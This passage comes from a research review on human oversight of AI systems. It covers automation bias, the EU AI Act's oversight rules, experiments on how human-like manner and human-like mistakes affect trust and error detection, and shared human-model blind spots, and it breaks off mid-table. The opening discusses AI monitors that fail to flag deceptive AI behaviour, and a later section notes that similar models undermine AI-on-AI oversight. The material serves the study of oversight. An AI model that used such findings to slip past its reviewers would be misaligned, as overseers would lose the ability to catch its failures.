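The follow-up also tried dividing each question into smaller parts and giving people the parts on which the model was unsure. This helped with questions about long texts but not with detecting deception. Given a conversation to check for suspicious AI behaviour, the model split the subject matter, such as gardening advice, into parts and left out whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. A supervisor who works only on the parts a machine selects may never consider the most important question.

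In both studies, AI confidence also determined which cases people judged and which the AI handled alone. In the DeepMind study, this raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 91.3% when people had the quotations and their answers were combined by majority vote. In the follow-up, the best accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and AI confidence did not identify those questions well. On the deception questions, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. An automated monitor does not get tired, but relying on one leaves the same problem, because somebody has to notice when it fails.

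### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, the people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

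In Skitka's experiment, awareness of automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Making staff aware of the bias may therefore not help them catch the problems their AI system misses.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding standard, that oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. Planting faults would be one way to test whether a company's overseers make harm less likely, because it shows how many errors they miss.

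Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions for policing and border control, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Skitka's pairs did no better than people working alone, but they shared a screen. Separate verification should catch more errors if the second person doesn't know what the first one decided and has evidence besides the system's match.

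## What human-like behaviour does to trust and checking

Planted faults, accountability and second reviewers leave the machine unchanged. Developers can also change how it behaves, and often make it more like a person so that it's easier to use. A system can resemble a person in some ways but not others.

### Four different properties

A system is human-like in manner if it has a name, face or voice, writes fluently, or calls itself "I". It has a human-like profile of abilities if it succeeds at what people find easy and fails at what they find hard. Its mistakes are human-like if a person could have made them. For example, someone copying figures from a form might read a handwritten 1 as a 7, but not as a Q.

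A system is predictable if its supervisor can tell in advance where it will succeed and where it will fail. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a calculator to show that a system can be predictable without being human-like. A calculator is far better than a person at arithmetic and can't talk or move, yet people know what to expect from it and rely on it without hesitation. Conversely, typing errors are very human mistakes but are hard to predict, because nobody can tell which word the next one will affect.

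Language models have a human manner, but their abilities differ greatly from people's. They can summarise vast amounts of text and use dozens of languages, yet fail to count the letters in a common word, a pattern researchers call a jagged frontier. Anthis and colleagues suggest that users learn a tool's limits from fewer examples when those limits match what they already expected. Resembling people can therefore make a system more predictable, but users can also learn an unexpected pattern if it is easy to notice or they have enough experience of it.

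People also see human qualities that no designer put there, such as a happy face in a car's headlights. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) therefore separates human-like output from users' perception of it. An experimenter who gives a machine a face still has to check whether the face makes people see the machine as more human.

Most experiments on these properties measured trust, ratings or willingness to use a system, not whether people checked it. Stated trust predicts monitoring only weakly, and it can change without a change in behaviour. *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018) describes work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback on a system's performance tended to raise the trust people reported, but their behaviour did not match. A few of the experiments measured whether people caught errors, but the errors were frequent.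 None measured whether people notice a rare failure after long use of a system that works.

### A car called Iris

Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) tested the effect of a human-like manner in a driving simulator in *The Mind in the Machine*. They gave each of 100 people an ordinary car, a car that could control its own steering and speed, or the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. About six minutes into the second drive, another car pulled out and hit them. The crash was practically unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault.

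People rated Iris as better able to think and sense its surroundings than the unnamed self-driving car (7.3 against 5.9 out of 10). They were also calmer after the crash with Iris, as measured by a combination of their heart rate and how startled they looked on video. But they did not report significantly more trust in one car than the other. The paper's main result, that human-like features increase trust, comes from averaging the questionnaire with the bodily reactions.

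A person who stays calm in a crash may trust the car, or may just find a voice soothing. People in the unnamed car heard much the same script from the experimenter, so the words are unlikely to explain the difference. Heart rate and startle were also only weakly correlated (0.28), so it is doubtful that both measured trust.

The videos also showed how long people looked away while the car was driving, which is the experiment's closest measure of checking. People with Iris looked away 2.7% of the time and people in the unnamed car 2.8%, or about ten seconds of a six-minute drive in both cases. People looked away so little that the experiment could hardly have detected an effect of the voice. IIHS's Volvo drivers became more distracted only after weeks, much longer than this experiment gave people.

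People blamed Iris less for the crash than they blamed the unnamed car, although neither was at fault. If people were equally lenient about Iris's own mistakes, they might learn less from those mistakes. Waytz and colleagues did not test this, because neither car made any.

### Trust in an adviser that gets worse

A human-like manner might make people slower to react when a system becomes unreliable. *Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which a computer, an avatar or a human gave people advice that gradually got worse. Trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, especially when people were more uncertain. When the advisers also tried to repair trust in a human-like way, the differences between them largely disappeared.

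A supervisor who keeps trusting a system after its performance declines isn't always making a mistake, although doing so looks dangerous. People often abandon a useful algorithm after seeing it make a minor error that they would forgive in a human adviser, so a little more patience could bring their trust closer to the level the algorithm's performance justifies. To tell patience from complacency, an experimenter would need to know how much trust the advice warranted at each stage.

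The finding may also be fragile. *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* reports a replication in which 60 participants guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. Participants guessed alone, saw the recommendation, rated their trust and then gave a final answer. The advice was 100% correct at first, then 67.5%, then 50%, and finally 0%. Trust declined somewhat differently across the advisers, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them.

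The replication used a different task, and every participant dealt with all four advisers, which may have encouraged people to compare the advisers' records. Reliability fell a long way in both studies. A supervisor whose machine fails once in 1,000 tasks sees no such drop and has to notice the one failure.

### A voice that carries information

Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) came closer to measuring this in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*. They had students identify ships through a simulated submarine periscope. A system called SAM suggested each ship's type and heading, and was wrong half the time. The students could accept its advice or enter their own answer, and learned at once whether they had been right.

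Some students heard SAM speak in a monotone, and others heard a more natural voice that rose and fell at random. The rest heard a voice that fell when the advice was right and rose, as if asking a question, on whichever part was wrong. Students found both inflected voices more human than the monotone.

Carter and colleagues used d′, from signal detection theory, to measure how well students told right advice from wrong. The d′ was 2.06 with the monotone and 2.16 with the random inflections, and their analysis favoured no difference between the two. With the informative inflections it was 4.54. The more human voice did no harm by itself, and it helped a great deal when its inflections gave accurate information about the advice.

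This is some of the best evidence against the idea that a human manner stops people noticing errors, because it measures detection. But nobody had reason to relax, since SAM's errors were very common and the experimenters had warned everyone that it struggled in haze and fog. The informative voice was also perfectly reliable, since a rising tone always marked an error. A language model that sounded unsure at the wrong moments would be more like the random voice, or worse.

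The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of a human-like face. Some students saw a picture of a humanoid robot and others saw a camera lens. The two groups' performance did not differ, but neither did their ratings of how human SAM seemed. A separate group of 17 people who saw both pictures rated the robot as more human, so the difference may be apparent only to people who can compare them.

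Other studies of appearance had similar results. Carter and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues of 25 studies from 1996 to 2005, in which adding a human-like face accounted for about 2% of the variation in both reported trust and behaviour such as task performance. Some later studies found larger effects. In one, a photograph of a young female doctor made younger people, but not older people, trust and rely on a medical app more. In other later studies, which used a simulated bomb-disposal robot, a drone and an industrial robot, human features had no effect on behaviour such as where people directed their attention.

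Disliking a machine's appearance doesn't protect people from its errors either. In *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement containing false details. The statement supposedly came from a robot that looked human, mechanical or something in between. The robot's appearance did not affect how far people were misled in either of two experiments, even when the researchers drew attention to how much people trusted it. The experiments measured belief in false information, which is closer to a commission error than a trust rating is.

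### Fluent language models

A chatbot conveys its manner and its answer in the same words, so an experimenter can't remove its fluency without changing the content. A robot's face is easier to isolate, because the experimenter can swap its picture for a lens. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks, points out that people act on these systems' suggestions and judge them much as they would a person's. If so, they may treat fluent writing as a sign of competence. This is reasonable with a human writer, who usually needs to understand a subject to write smoothly about it, but not with a model that writes just as smoothly when it is wrong.

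In the experiment by Park and colleagues, readers reported errors less often when an AI model's reasoning used confident wording. This is only partial evidence about human-like behaviour, because confidence is one part of a human manner and a terse machine can sound confident too.

People who work in technology also worry about human-like AI. For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 30 people in the United States, including engineers, designers, product managers and policy analysts. The participants described a wide range of hazards to individuals, to their own fields and to society, and had competing ideas of what "human-like" meant. Only four of them worked on training models, and the groups met in October and November 2023, before most people had supervised an AI agent.

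Excessive trust in fluent output was one of the hazards that motivated the research. The organisers used deliberately simple statements about human-like AI to prompt discussion in focus groups, which can show what workers have noticed or fear. They did not measure how often workers checked answers or missed errors. Workers who know about the hazard might even check more than other people do.

### Expecting a machine to be like us

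A supervisor who doesn't know a system's limits tends to judge it at first by their own abilities. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) cites evidence that people form their first estimates of what an AI agent will do this way. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found a similar pattern for choices. Participants predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf in a series of decision problems, and the researchers compared the average prediction with what the model and other people actually chose.

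The researchers scored each prediction on a scale from 0, if it matched the average human choice, to 1, if it matched the model's average choice, with 0.5 halfway between. For example, if people gave away $20 on average and the model gave away $40, a prediction of $25 would score well below 0.5. Participants' predictions were substantially closer to the human choices than to the model's.

The experiment measured predictions and did not require anyone to supervise the model. But it suggests that supervisors who expect a jagged system to have a human profile of abilities will check the hard tasks and may leave the easy ones unchecked. A system that did have a human profile would fit their expectations better from the start.

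### Mistakes on easy tasks

People seem to lose trust in a system that fails where they would have succeeded. In 2006 Madhavan and colleagues had people search for targets with an automated aid. For some participants the aid missed targets only on difficult trials, and for others it missed them on easy ones. A second experiment also varied whether the aid missed targets or raised false alarms.

People who had seen the aid make errors on easy trials trusted it less, disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, and did worse overall. Obvious errors therefore made people use the aid less than they should have. The experiments do not show that people who saw errors only on difficult trials checked too little. Still, if obvious errors make people wary, a system that never makes them will not trigger that wariness.

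Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, kept accuracy constant and changed only where the mistakes occurred. Participants read 30 sentences that shoppers had written about a jacket or a laptop. Each sentence was labelled "jacket" or "laptop", and participants decided whether the label was right. Ten sentences were easy ("it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too"), ten were difficult, and ten were practically impossible ("I am going to buy a new cheap one").

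In three groups of 45 people, eight of the 30 labels were wrong, an accuracy of 73%. All eight mistakes were on easy sentences in one group, difficult ones in another and impossible ones in the third. Participants then estimated how many labels had been correct.

| Where the eight mistakes fell | Accuracy as people estimated it | Agreement with the ten labels of that kind | Wrong labels accepted (calculated) |
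|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 66% | 21% | About 1% |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 58% | About 50% |
| Impossible sentences | 78% | 67% | About 64% |

The last column needs a calculation because two of the ten labels were correct, so agreeing with them was not a mistake. The calculation assumes that people accepted these two as often as the other groups accepted correct labels on the same kind of sentence. For the difficult sentences, that was about 90%, or 1.8 of the two. People agreed with 5.8 labels in total, so they accepted about 4 of the 8 wrong ones.

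The participants thought well of the human-like system because they hadn't found its mistakes, not because they liked it. Several explained that they agreed with the label whenever they were in doubt, and even the most careful reader can't tell which product "a new cheap one" refers to. Papenmeier and colleagues never told participants who or what had produced the labels, so the effect doesn't depend on beliefs about machines.

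The result comes closer than most to measuring whether people detect failures. It also bears on apparent reliability, since labels that were 73% accurate seemed anywhere from 66% to 78% accurate. But more than a quarter of the labels were wrong, and the task took about 12 minutes. Participants also had to judge every label, so the experiment does not test whether people stop checking.

According to Anthis and colleagues, Raux and Dreyfuss also found that people give lower estimates of an AI system's accuracy after it fails at an easy task than after it fails at a hard one. This inference is sensible for a person, since a student who can't add is unlikely to manage calculus, but it can be badly wrong for a language model, which may miscount letters and still write a good summary. Raux and Dreyfuss measured estimated accuracy, so their result doesn't show what people would then check.

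### Plausible and implausible misses

Even on the same task, some mistakes can also be easier to excuse than others. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed people sequences of ten railway images in which a simulated AI system had highlighted the people it detected. Sometimes the system missed someone who was hard to see, for instance because they were far away, partly hidden or in an unusual posture, and sometimes it missed someone in plain view. In the first of three experiments, 33 participants rated the system's performance from 0 to 100.

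They gave the system an average rating of 95.0 when it found everyone, 66.2 when it made a plausible miss and 53.9 when it made an implausible one. People were therefore a little more forgiving of plausible misses, but the drop from perfect performance to a plausible miss was more than twice as large as the further drop to an implausible one. Even when the missed person was barely visible, ratings only reached about 70.

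Danger affected the scores more than plausibility did. When the system made a plausible miss, it scored 36.3 if the missed person was close to the train and in its path, but 81.9 if the person was far away and outside its path. Participants reacted this way even though they had been told in an instruction video that the system could not judge risk and only had to detect people.

This complicates the comparison between the two kinds of miss, because the people in the implausible misses tended to be closer to the train. Among people close to the train and in its path, the order was reversed, with plausible misses scoring 36.3 and implausible ones 44.9. Those averages come from different scenes, so they don't prove that plausible misses are worse there, but they make the overall 12-point gap a poor estimate of how much people forgive a mistake for being human-like.

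Müller measured ratings, and the display made the system's mistakes easier to detect. Participants saw each original image beside the highlighted version and had to judge the system for every image. The system also made mistakes in two-thirds of the sequences. The ratings can't show whether someone who excuses a plausible miss after seeing it would have spotted it while doing another job. Müller also cites research by Huegli and colleagues in which a detector's mistakes reduced people's performance without reducing their trust.

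### An experiment in which difficulty did not matter

Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy tasks to discourage people from using an AI tool, but found no clear sign of this. Their 577 participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to branching ones of seven. It failed at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The price was random, and only participants who had bid at least that much paid it and got to use the tool. People therefore had a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth, since a lower bid could lose them a good deal and a higher one could make them overpay.

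The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. It was $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161). On a questionnaire, people expected AI to be slightly less useful after easy failures than after hard ones (p = 0.036), but this was a secondary measure.

The bids were a rather insensitive measure. If the tool kept working as well as it had in the demonstration, the chance to use it was worth about $0.45 to someone who had seen one failure in ten and $0.25 to someone who had seen five. That is a fall of 20 cents, but the bids fell by only six. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, and some may have doubted their own ability or disliked gambling. Any effect of difficulty on the bids would probably have shrunk in the same way. The result is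 compatible with no effect, but also with an effect of three or four cents, about as much as two additional failures lowered the bids.

This result may also differ from Papenmeier's because participants received different feedback. In the diagram experiment, they learned whether each attempt had succeeded and then saw a summary that included the percentage of errors. In the experiment with jackets and laptops, they got no feedback and had to find the mistakes themselves. Mistakes on hard cases may improve a system's reputation mainly because people don't notice them, in which case telling people the error rate would remove most of the benefit. This explanation fits both experiments, but neither tested it, and Madhavan's results suggest that easy mistakes may do some damage for reasons other than being noticeable.

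The bids also measure willingness to use a tool, which people decide on before there is any work to check. Someone who pays $0.25 for the tool could still examine the diagram more closely than someone who pays $0.23.

### Models trained to look where people look

Researchers can also make a system more human-like by training it to attend to what people attend to. If people then agree with it more, they may be responding to the resemblance or only to better advice. *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022) offers a chance to separate these explanations.

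Boyd and colleagues asked participants to judge whether pictures of faces were real or computer-generated, first alone and then with help from AI. Some of the AI models had ordinary training, while others, the human-guided models, had learned from marks that people made on the parts of a face that influenced their decisions. Participants agreed with the human-guided models 60% of the time and with the ordinary ones 50%. But the human-guided models were also more accurate, at 60% against 50%, and the researchers conclude that people recognised the better models and trusted them more.

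Accuracy alone does not explain a gap that large very well. Without help, people were right about 56% of the time. If they ignored the AI and their mistakes were unrelated to its mistakes, they would agree with a model that is right 60% of the time in about 51% of cases (0.56 × 0.6 when both are right, plus 0.44 × 0.4 when both are wrong). They would agree with a model that is right half the time in 50% of cases. That difference accounts for about one point of the gap, and the remaining nine would have to come from people noticing which model was better.

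A later comparison makes that hard to believe. On a smaller set of images, Boyd and colleagues added invented predictions that were right 90% of the time. People agreed with these 62.8% of the time, compared with 57.3% for the ordinary models, even though the invented predictions were 40 points more accurate.

On the same smaller set, the ten-point gap disappeared: people agreed with the human-guided models slightly less than with the ordinary ones, 55.8% against 57.3%. This counts against the explanation that people agreed more with the human-guided models because those models resembled them, perhaps by making the same mistakes. The original gap may have come from different images, or from the heat maps that some of the original participants also saw.

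The heat maps showed which parts of a face had influenced the model, and those of the human-guided models were closer to the areas people had marked. When people saw a heat map with the model's answer, they generally agreed with the model more, and were right less often, than when they saw the answer alone. This happened with both kinds of model, so it is better evidence about the effect of explanations than about that of human-likeness. A proper test of human-likeness would compare two models with the same accuracy but different mistakes, and count how many of each model's mistakes people caught.

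## The argument that human-like AI would weaken supervision

When asked which of a fox, a starfish and a cat is the odd one out, most people choose the starfish, but most image-recognition models choose the cat because they give more weight to background colour and texture. Google DeepMind has developed a way to make such models choose more like people do. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain that current systems "sometimes behave in surprising ways" and call the work a step towards "more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems".

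### Why make models more human-like?

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) trained one model to imitate people's odd-one-out choices, used it to generate millions more, and retrained other models on them. They report that the retrained models were better at recognising images, including some that other models tend to get wrong. The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. When the pictures showed very different kinds of thing, its correlation with the time people took to choose was about 0.5 after retraining, up from at most 0.18 before. If that carried over to real work, supervisors could use their own hesitation as a guide to where the model was likely to fail.

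Other researchers state this hope more directly. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, argue that a model with human-like errors is "more predictable and interpretable in deployment". Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, suggest training language models to make more human-like mistakes, perhaps by penalising less intelligible ones more heavily. They point out that society already has good ways to catch human mistakes, such as counting surgical instruments after an operation. People can also roughly predict one another's mistakes. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and may admit to not knowing calculus. A language model's mistakes are spread more widely across topics, and it sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

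None of these publications tested whether people supervise human-like models better. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that matching human performance perfectly may not be desirable, because human judgement is flawed. The review *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) reports that a more human-like internal organisation does not always lead to more human-like behaviour. It therefore does not guarantee more human-like mistakes.

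### The worry in five premises

The argument against human-like AI runs as follows:

1. Supervisors check a system less as it comes to seem reliable and familiar.
2. Human-like behaviour makes a system seem more reliable than its record warrants.
3. That impression leads supervisors to check less.
4. The checks they skip would have caught serious failures.
5. Being better able to predict the system's failures does not make up for the lost checks.

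The proposals above are about the mistakes a system makes, so experiments on voices and faces bear on them only indirectly.

Premise 1 has the most support, including the flight simulator evidence and the Volvo drivers who grew more distracted over a month. It may often be sensible to check a reliable machine less, but that doesn't undermine the argument, because the supervisor's error comes in at premise 2, when the system seems better than it is. A bigger problem is that "familiar" covers two different things. The drivers got to know their cars over weeks of use, whereas a human-like model might feel familiar on the first day. Nobody has shown that this second kind of familiarity reduces checking.

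Papenmeier's experiment with sentences about jackets and laptops is the best evidence for premise 2, but it supports the premise only partly. A human-like system would presumably make its mistakes on the difficult and practically impossible sentences, and people rated such systems about right or slightly too high. They underrated the system that made odd mistakes, on easy sentences, by more than they overrated the others. Human-like mistakes might therefore keep people from underrating a system as well as lead them to overrate it.

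Those participants had to judge every label, though. A supervisor who checks only some of the work will miss more failures, especially human-like ones. Fluency can also make a system seem more reliable. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluency, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Premise 2 is plausible for silent failures, but the size of the effect is unknown.

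Premise 3 has the least direct support, because no experiment has compared how often people check systems that make human-like mistakes with how often they check systems that make odd ones. Stated trust predicts monitoring only weakly, and a supervisor who followed the checking rule would rarely act differently because of a slightly flattering impression of the system. In Papenmeier's experiment, people who saw mistakes on impossible sentences thought that about 22% of the labels were wrong, when 27% were. A supervisor who underestimated a system's fault rate by the same proportion, and stopped checking when it seemed to fall below one in 500, would stop too early only if the true rate was between one in 500 and about one in 410.

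However, if they notice only a third of the failures, they could stop checking when the true failure rate is as high as one in 170. A small difference at the start might also grow, because each skipped check can hide a failure and make the system seem more reliable. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that premise 3 is true, but it remains a guess until someone measures how much people check.

### How much do skipped checks matter?

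Premise 4 depends on how good the checks were. Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed only 39% of silent defects. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the errors researchers had planted.

Suppose an AI system makes twelve serious errors a month and its reviewers catch four. If the reviewers skip half of their checks at random, they catch two, and ten errors get through instead of eight. This is a real loss, but most of the errors were getting through anyway. Complacency does more damage where the checks are good, as on the Royal Majesty, whose officers had a working Loran-C receiver beside them.

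Human-like mistakes may also be harder to catch, and skipping a check that would have missed the error does not reduce safety. This would weaken part of the complacency argument against human-like AI, but only because checks would catch fewer errors, a problem that would exist even if supervisors never relaxed.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose a model errs in 5% of cases and a reviewer who checks all its work misses 20% of the errors. Undetected errors then make up 1% of cases (0.05 × 0.20). A second model also errs in 5% of cases, but the reviewer finds those cases hard too and misses 60% of the errors, so undetected errors make up 3% of cases. The reviewer is equally diligent with both models. The second model would need an error rate of about 1.7% to be as safe as the first.

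Abandoning the review would raise undetected errors from 1% to 5% with the first model, but only from 3% to 5% with the second. Shared blind spots therefore make lost checks less of a concern, because a reviewer who shares the model's blind spots was catching fewer of its errors to begin with.

Anthis and colleagues note that a person and an AI system with the same factual knowledge may do no better on a quiz together than either would alone. Software engineers have seen a similar problem. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated. A likely reason is that some inputs are hard for any program to handle.

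People and current AI models also tend to fail on some of the same cases. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people with four AI models at detecting synthetic images that might be used as legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation between people being right and any one model being right was between 0.26 and 0.34, while the correlation between pairs of models was between 0.66 and 0.84.

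The paper calls the overlap between people and models weak, but when errors are rare, even a weak correlation can do a lot of harm. In the worked example, the reviewer would get 20% of all cases wrong when working alone. A correlation of 0.23 between the reviewer's mistakes and the model's raises the share of the model's errors that the reviewer misses from 20% to 60%. The correlations from the image study can't be applied directly to other work, because their effect depends on how common mistakes are, but they do suggest that the second model in the example is realistic.

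In fact-checking, too, people and AI partly struggle with the same items. In Jain and colleagues' study, the majority answer of people working without the AI was right for 80.6% of all the sentences, but for only 71.3% of those the AI was least confident about. The AI's own accuracy dropped much more on those sentences. In medicine, Amoei and colleagues cite evidence that tumours radiologists find hard to see on mammograms tend to be hard for AI too. They also cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases, in which the models' errors were more similar to one another's than to doctors' errors.

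Other tests find much less overlap between human and model errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave simple puzzles to people and 18 recent models. People were right 76% of the time on mathematical and rule-following puzzles and 84% of the time on visual ones. The models did better on the mathematical and rule-following puzzles (98%) than on the visual ones (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do worse where people did better. But the researchers chose puzzles that made at least one model fail, and people answered a larger set than the models did, so the contrast may be less sharp in ordinary work. Xu, Dickens and colleagues tested 31 vision models on distorted pictures, and no model's errors matched people's nearly as closely as people's errors matched one another's.

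Current models therefore share some blind spots with people, but generally fewer than they share with each other, so human reviewers can catch some mistakes that AI reviewers would miss. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which makes one model less useful for checking another. Training models to make the same mistakes as people could reduce human reviewers' advantage.

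The overlap between human and AI mistakes may also grow without anyone intending it. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, tested 38 models on 383 logic problems designed to produce human fallacies. In a typical problem, someone is either quiet and clever or tall and athletic, and we then learn that she is quiet. People tend to conclude that she is clever, although she might be quiet, tall and athletic. More capable models were no more accurate, but a larger share of their mistakes were ones that a theory of human reasoning predicts (a correlation of 0.36). The models were all from early 2025 or before, and problems built around fallacies can't show how human-like a model's mistakes are elsewhere.

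A model can also pick up the blind spots of its user. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial in which a model and a doctor both listed possible diagnoses. The model's list included all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. Someone asking an AI system for a second opinion should therefore withhold their own until it has answered.

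Defenders of human-like models can reply that organisations already have people review one another's work. A model that made the same mistakes as a colleague, equally often, should be no harder to review than the colleague. This is a fair reply to the claim that such a model would be impossible to supervise, but a reviewer might catch more mistakes from an equally accurate model that failed in other ways.

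Before buying a system, a hospital could measure how often its doctors and the model are wrong on the same cases. Amoei and colleagues propose doing this by having doctors diagnose a set of cases unaided and running the model on the same set. In their invented example, doctors err in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%. The test needs many cases. At those error rates, a doctor and a model with unrelated errors would pass it only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases, and 60% with 20,000.

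### Knowing where to look

Human-like mistakes are easier to predict, and this advantage may outweigh the drawbacks above. A supervisor who can predict where a system will fail can check there and leave the rest unchecked. Müller cites studies in which people could often predict which images an AI system would misclassify, apparently by considering what they would find hard to see themselves.

The failures of current language models are harder to anticipate. Kelly and colleagues wrote each puzzle in four closely related versions. When one of the twelve best models failed on one version, it usually solved the other three on every attempt, so a supervisor who finds one failure learns little about where to look for the next.

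Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 1,000 tasks, and its supervisor starts by checking the tasks that look hardest. If the errors are odd by human standards, they are scattered at random, but the supervisor recognises 80% of the errors in the tasks they check. If the errors are human-like, 16 of the 20 fall among the 100 tasks that look hardest, but the supervisor recognises only 40% of the errors in the tasks they check.

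| Tasks checked (of 1,000) | Odd errors caught (of 20) | Human-like errors caught (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 440 | 7 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 8 |

With time for only 100 checks, the supervisor catches four times as many errors from the human-like system, even though the two share blind spots. The odd system becomes safer only if the supervisor can check more than about 440 tasks. A human-like system therefore suits work that people can only sample, such as the output of an agent that produces more than anyone could read. It is a poor choice where someone checks everything, as when two doctors read every scan.

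The same numbers can be used to test premise 5. A supervisor of the human-like system could check 25 of the hardest-looking tasks and catch 1.6 errors, as many as they would catch by checking 100 tasks from the odd system. With these figures, complacency would have to cut checking by more than three-quarters to outweigh the benefit of prediction.

Real supervisors may benefit less from being able to predict where a system will fail, because this only helps if they keep checking. Prediction can also mislead them about the remaining errors. In the example, four of the 20 errors fall among the 900 tasks that look easier, which a confident supervisor never checks. If those four include the most serious failure, the supervisor will miss it even while catching more errors overall. A model that is human-like in most ways but occasionally fails very oddly might be especially dangerous, since people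 would learn from its usual behaviour to look in the wrong place.

Premise 5 is therefore unproven, and false in some realistic cases. It is most likely to be true when supervisors have time to check nearly everything or when the worst failures are the unpredictable ones.

### Do odd mistakes keep people alert?

In simulator experiments published in 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people caught far more of a computer's failures when its reliability kept changing than when it stayed constant. Odd mistakes might keep supervisors alert in the same way, by preventing them from settling into a fixed view of the system.

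But those experiments varied how often the computer failed, while every failure was of the same kind, so people knew exactly what to look for. An AI system that makes odd mistakes might fail at a steady rate. If it fails once in 200 tasks, its supervisor gets no more reminders than the supervisor of a human-like system with the same failure rate, unless the odd failures are easier to notice.

They may well be easier to notice, and people who notice a failure tend to check more afterwards. But that benefit would come from the failures being visible, and the simulator result is not evidence for it. The benefit might also be narrow, since the AutoCAMS students seemed to learn to look only for the kind of failure they had met. Someone who has seen an AI system miscount the letters in a word may start checking only its counting.

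Odd mistakes can also drive people away from a system worth using, as errors on easy trials did in Madhavan's experiments. Anthis and colleagues found no clear effect of this kind overall, but they saw a sign of one among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. After five failures on easy diagrams, these participants bid about nine cents less for the tool than others did. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

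Abandoning a system can be worse than supervising it badly. In the worked example, the reviewer gets 20% of cases wrong when working alone, but misses errors in only 1% or 3% of cases when reviewing a model's work.

Schneier and Sanders also suggest leaving the mistakes odd and inventing new checks for them. For example, a supervisor can ask a model the same question several times in slightly different words and see whether the answers disagree, which would annoy a person. The results from *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that simple repetition would help only partly. About half of the models' shortfall in reliability came from puzzles they sometimes solved, where repetition could reveal a problem. The other half came from puzzles they got wrong on all six attempts.

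### An experiment that would decide the matter

Researchers could test the argument by comparing two AI systems that fail equally often but on different cases, and letting people use them long enough to form habits. Suppose both systems copy amounts from scanned expense forms into a database and get one form in 200 wrong, with the same average loss. One misreads smudged or badly written figures, as a clerk might, while the other misreads clearly printed figures for no visible reason. The systems look identical on screen, so they differ only in their mistakes.

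Participants would approve the entries while answering customers' messages, because complacency appears mainly when other work competes for attention. They could open any original scan with one click, and the computer would record each click. They could also turn the system off and type the figures themselves. Each person would handle 200 forms a day for four weeks, or 4,000 forms in total, with about 20 unannounced errors among them.

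On the last day, both systems would make the same serious error on the same form, which would be neither very easy nor very hard to read. In Papenmeier's experiment, the mistakes differed between groups, so the results could not show whether people missed a mistake because they weren't suspicious or because it was hard to see. Using the same final error for everyone removes that problem.

| | If human-like mistakes cause complacency | If human-like mistakes help supervision |
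|---|---|---|
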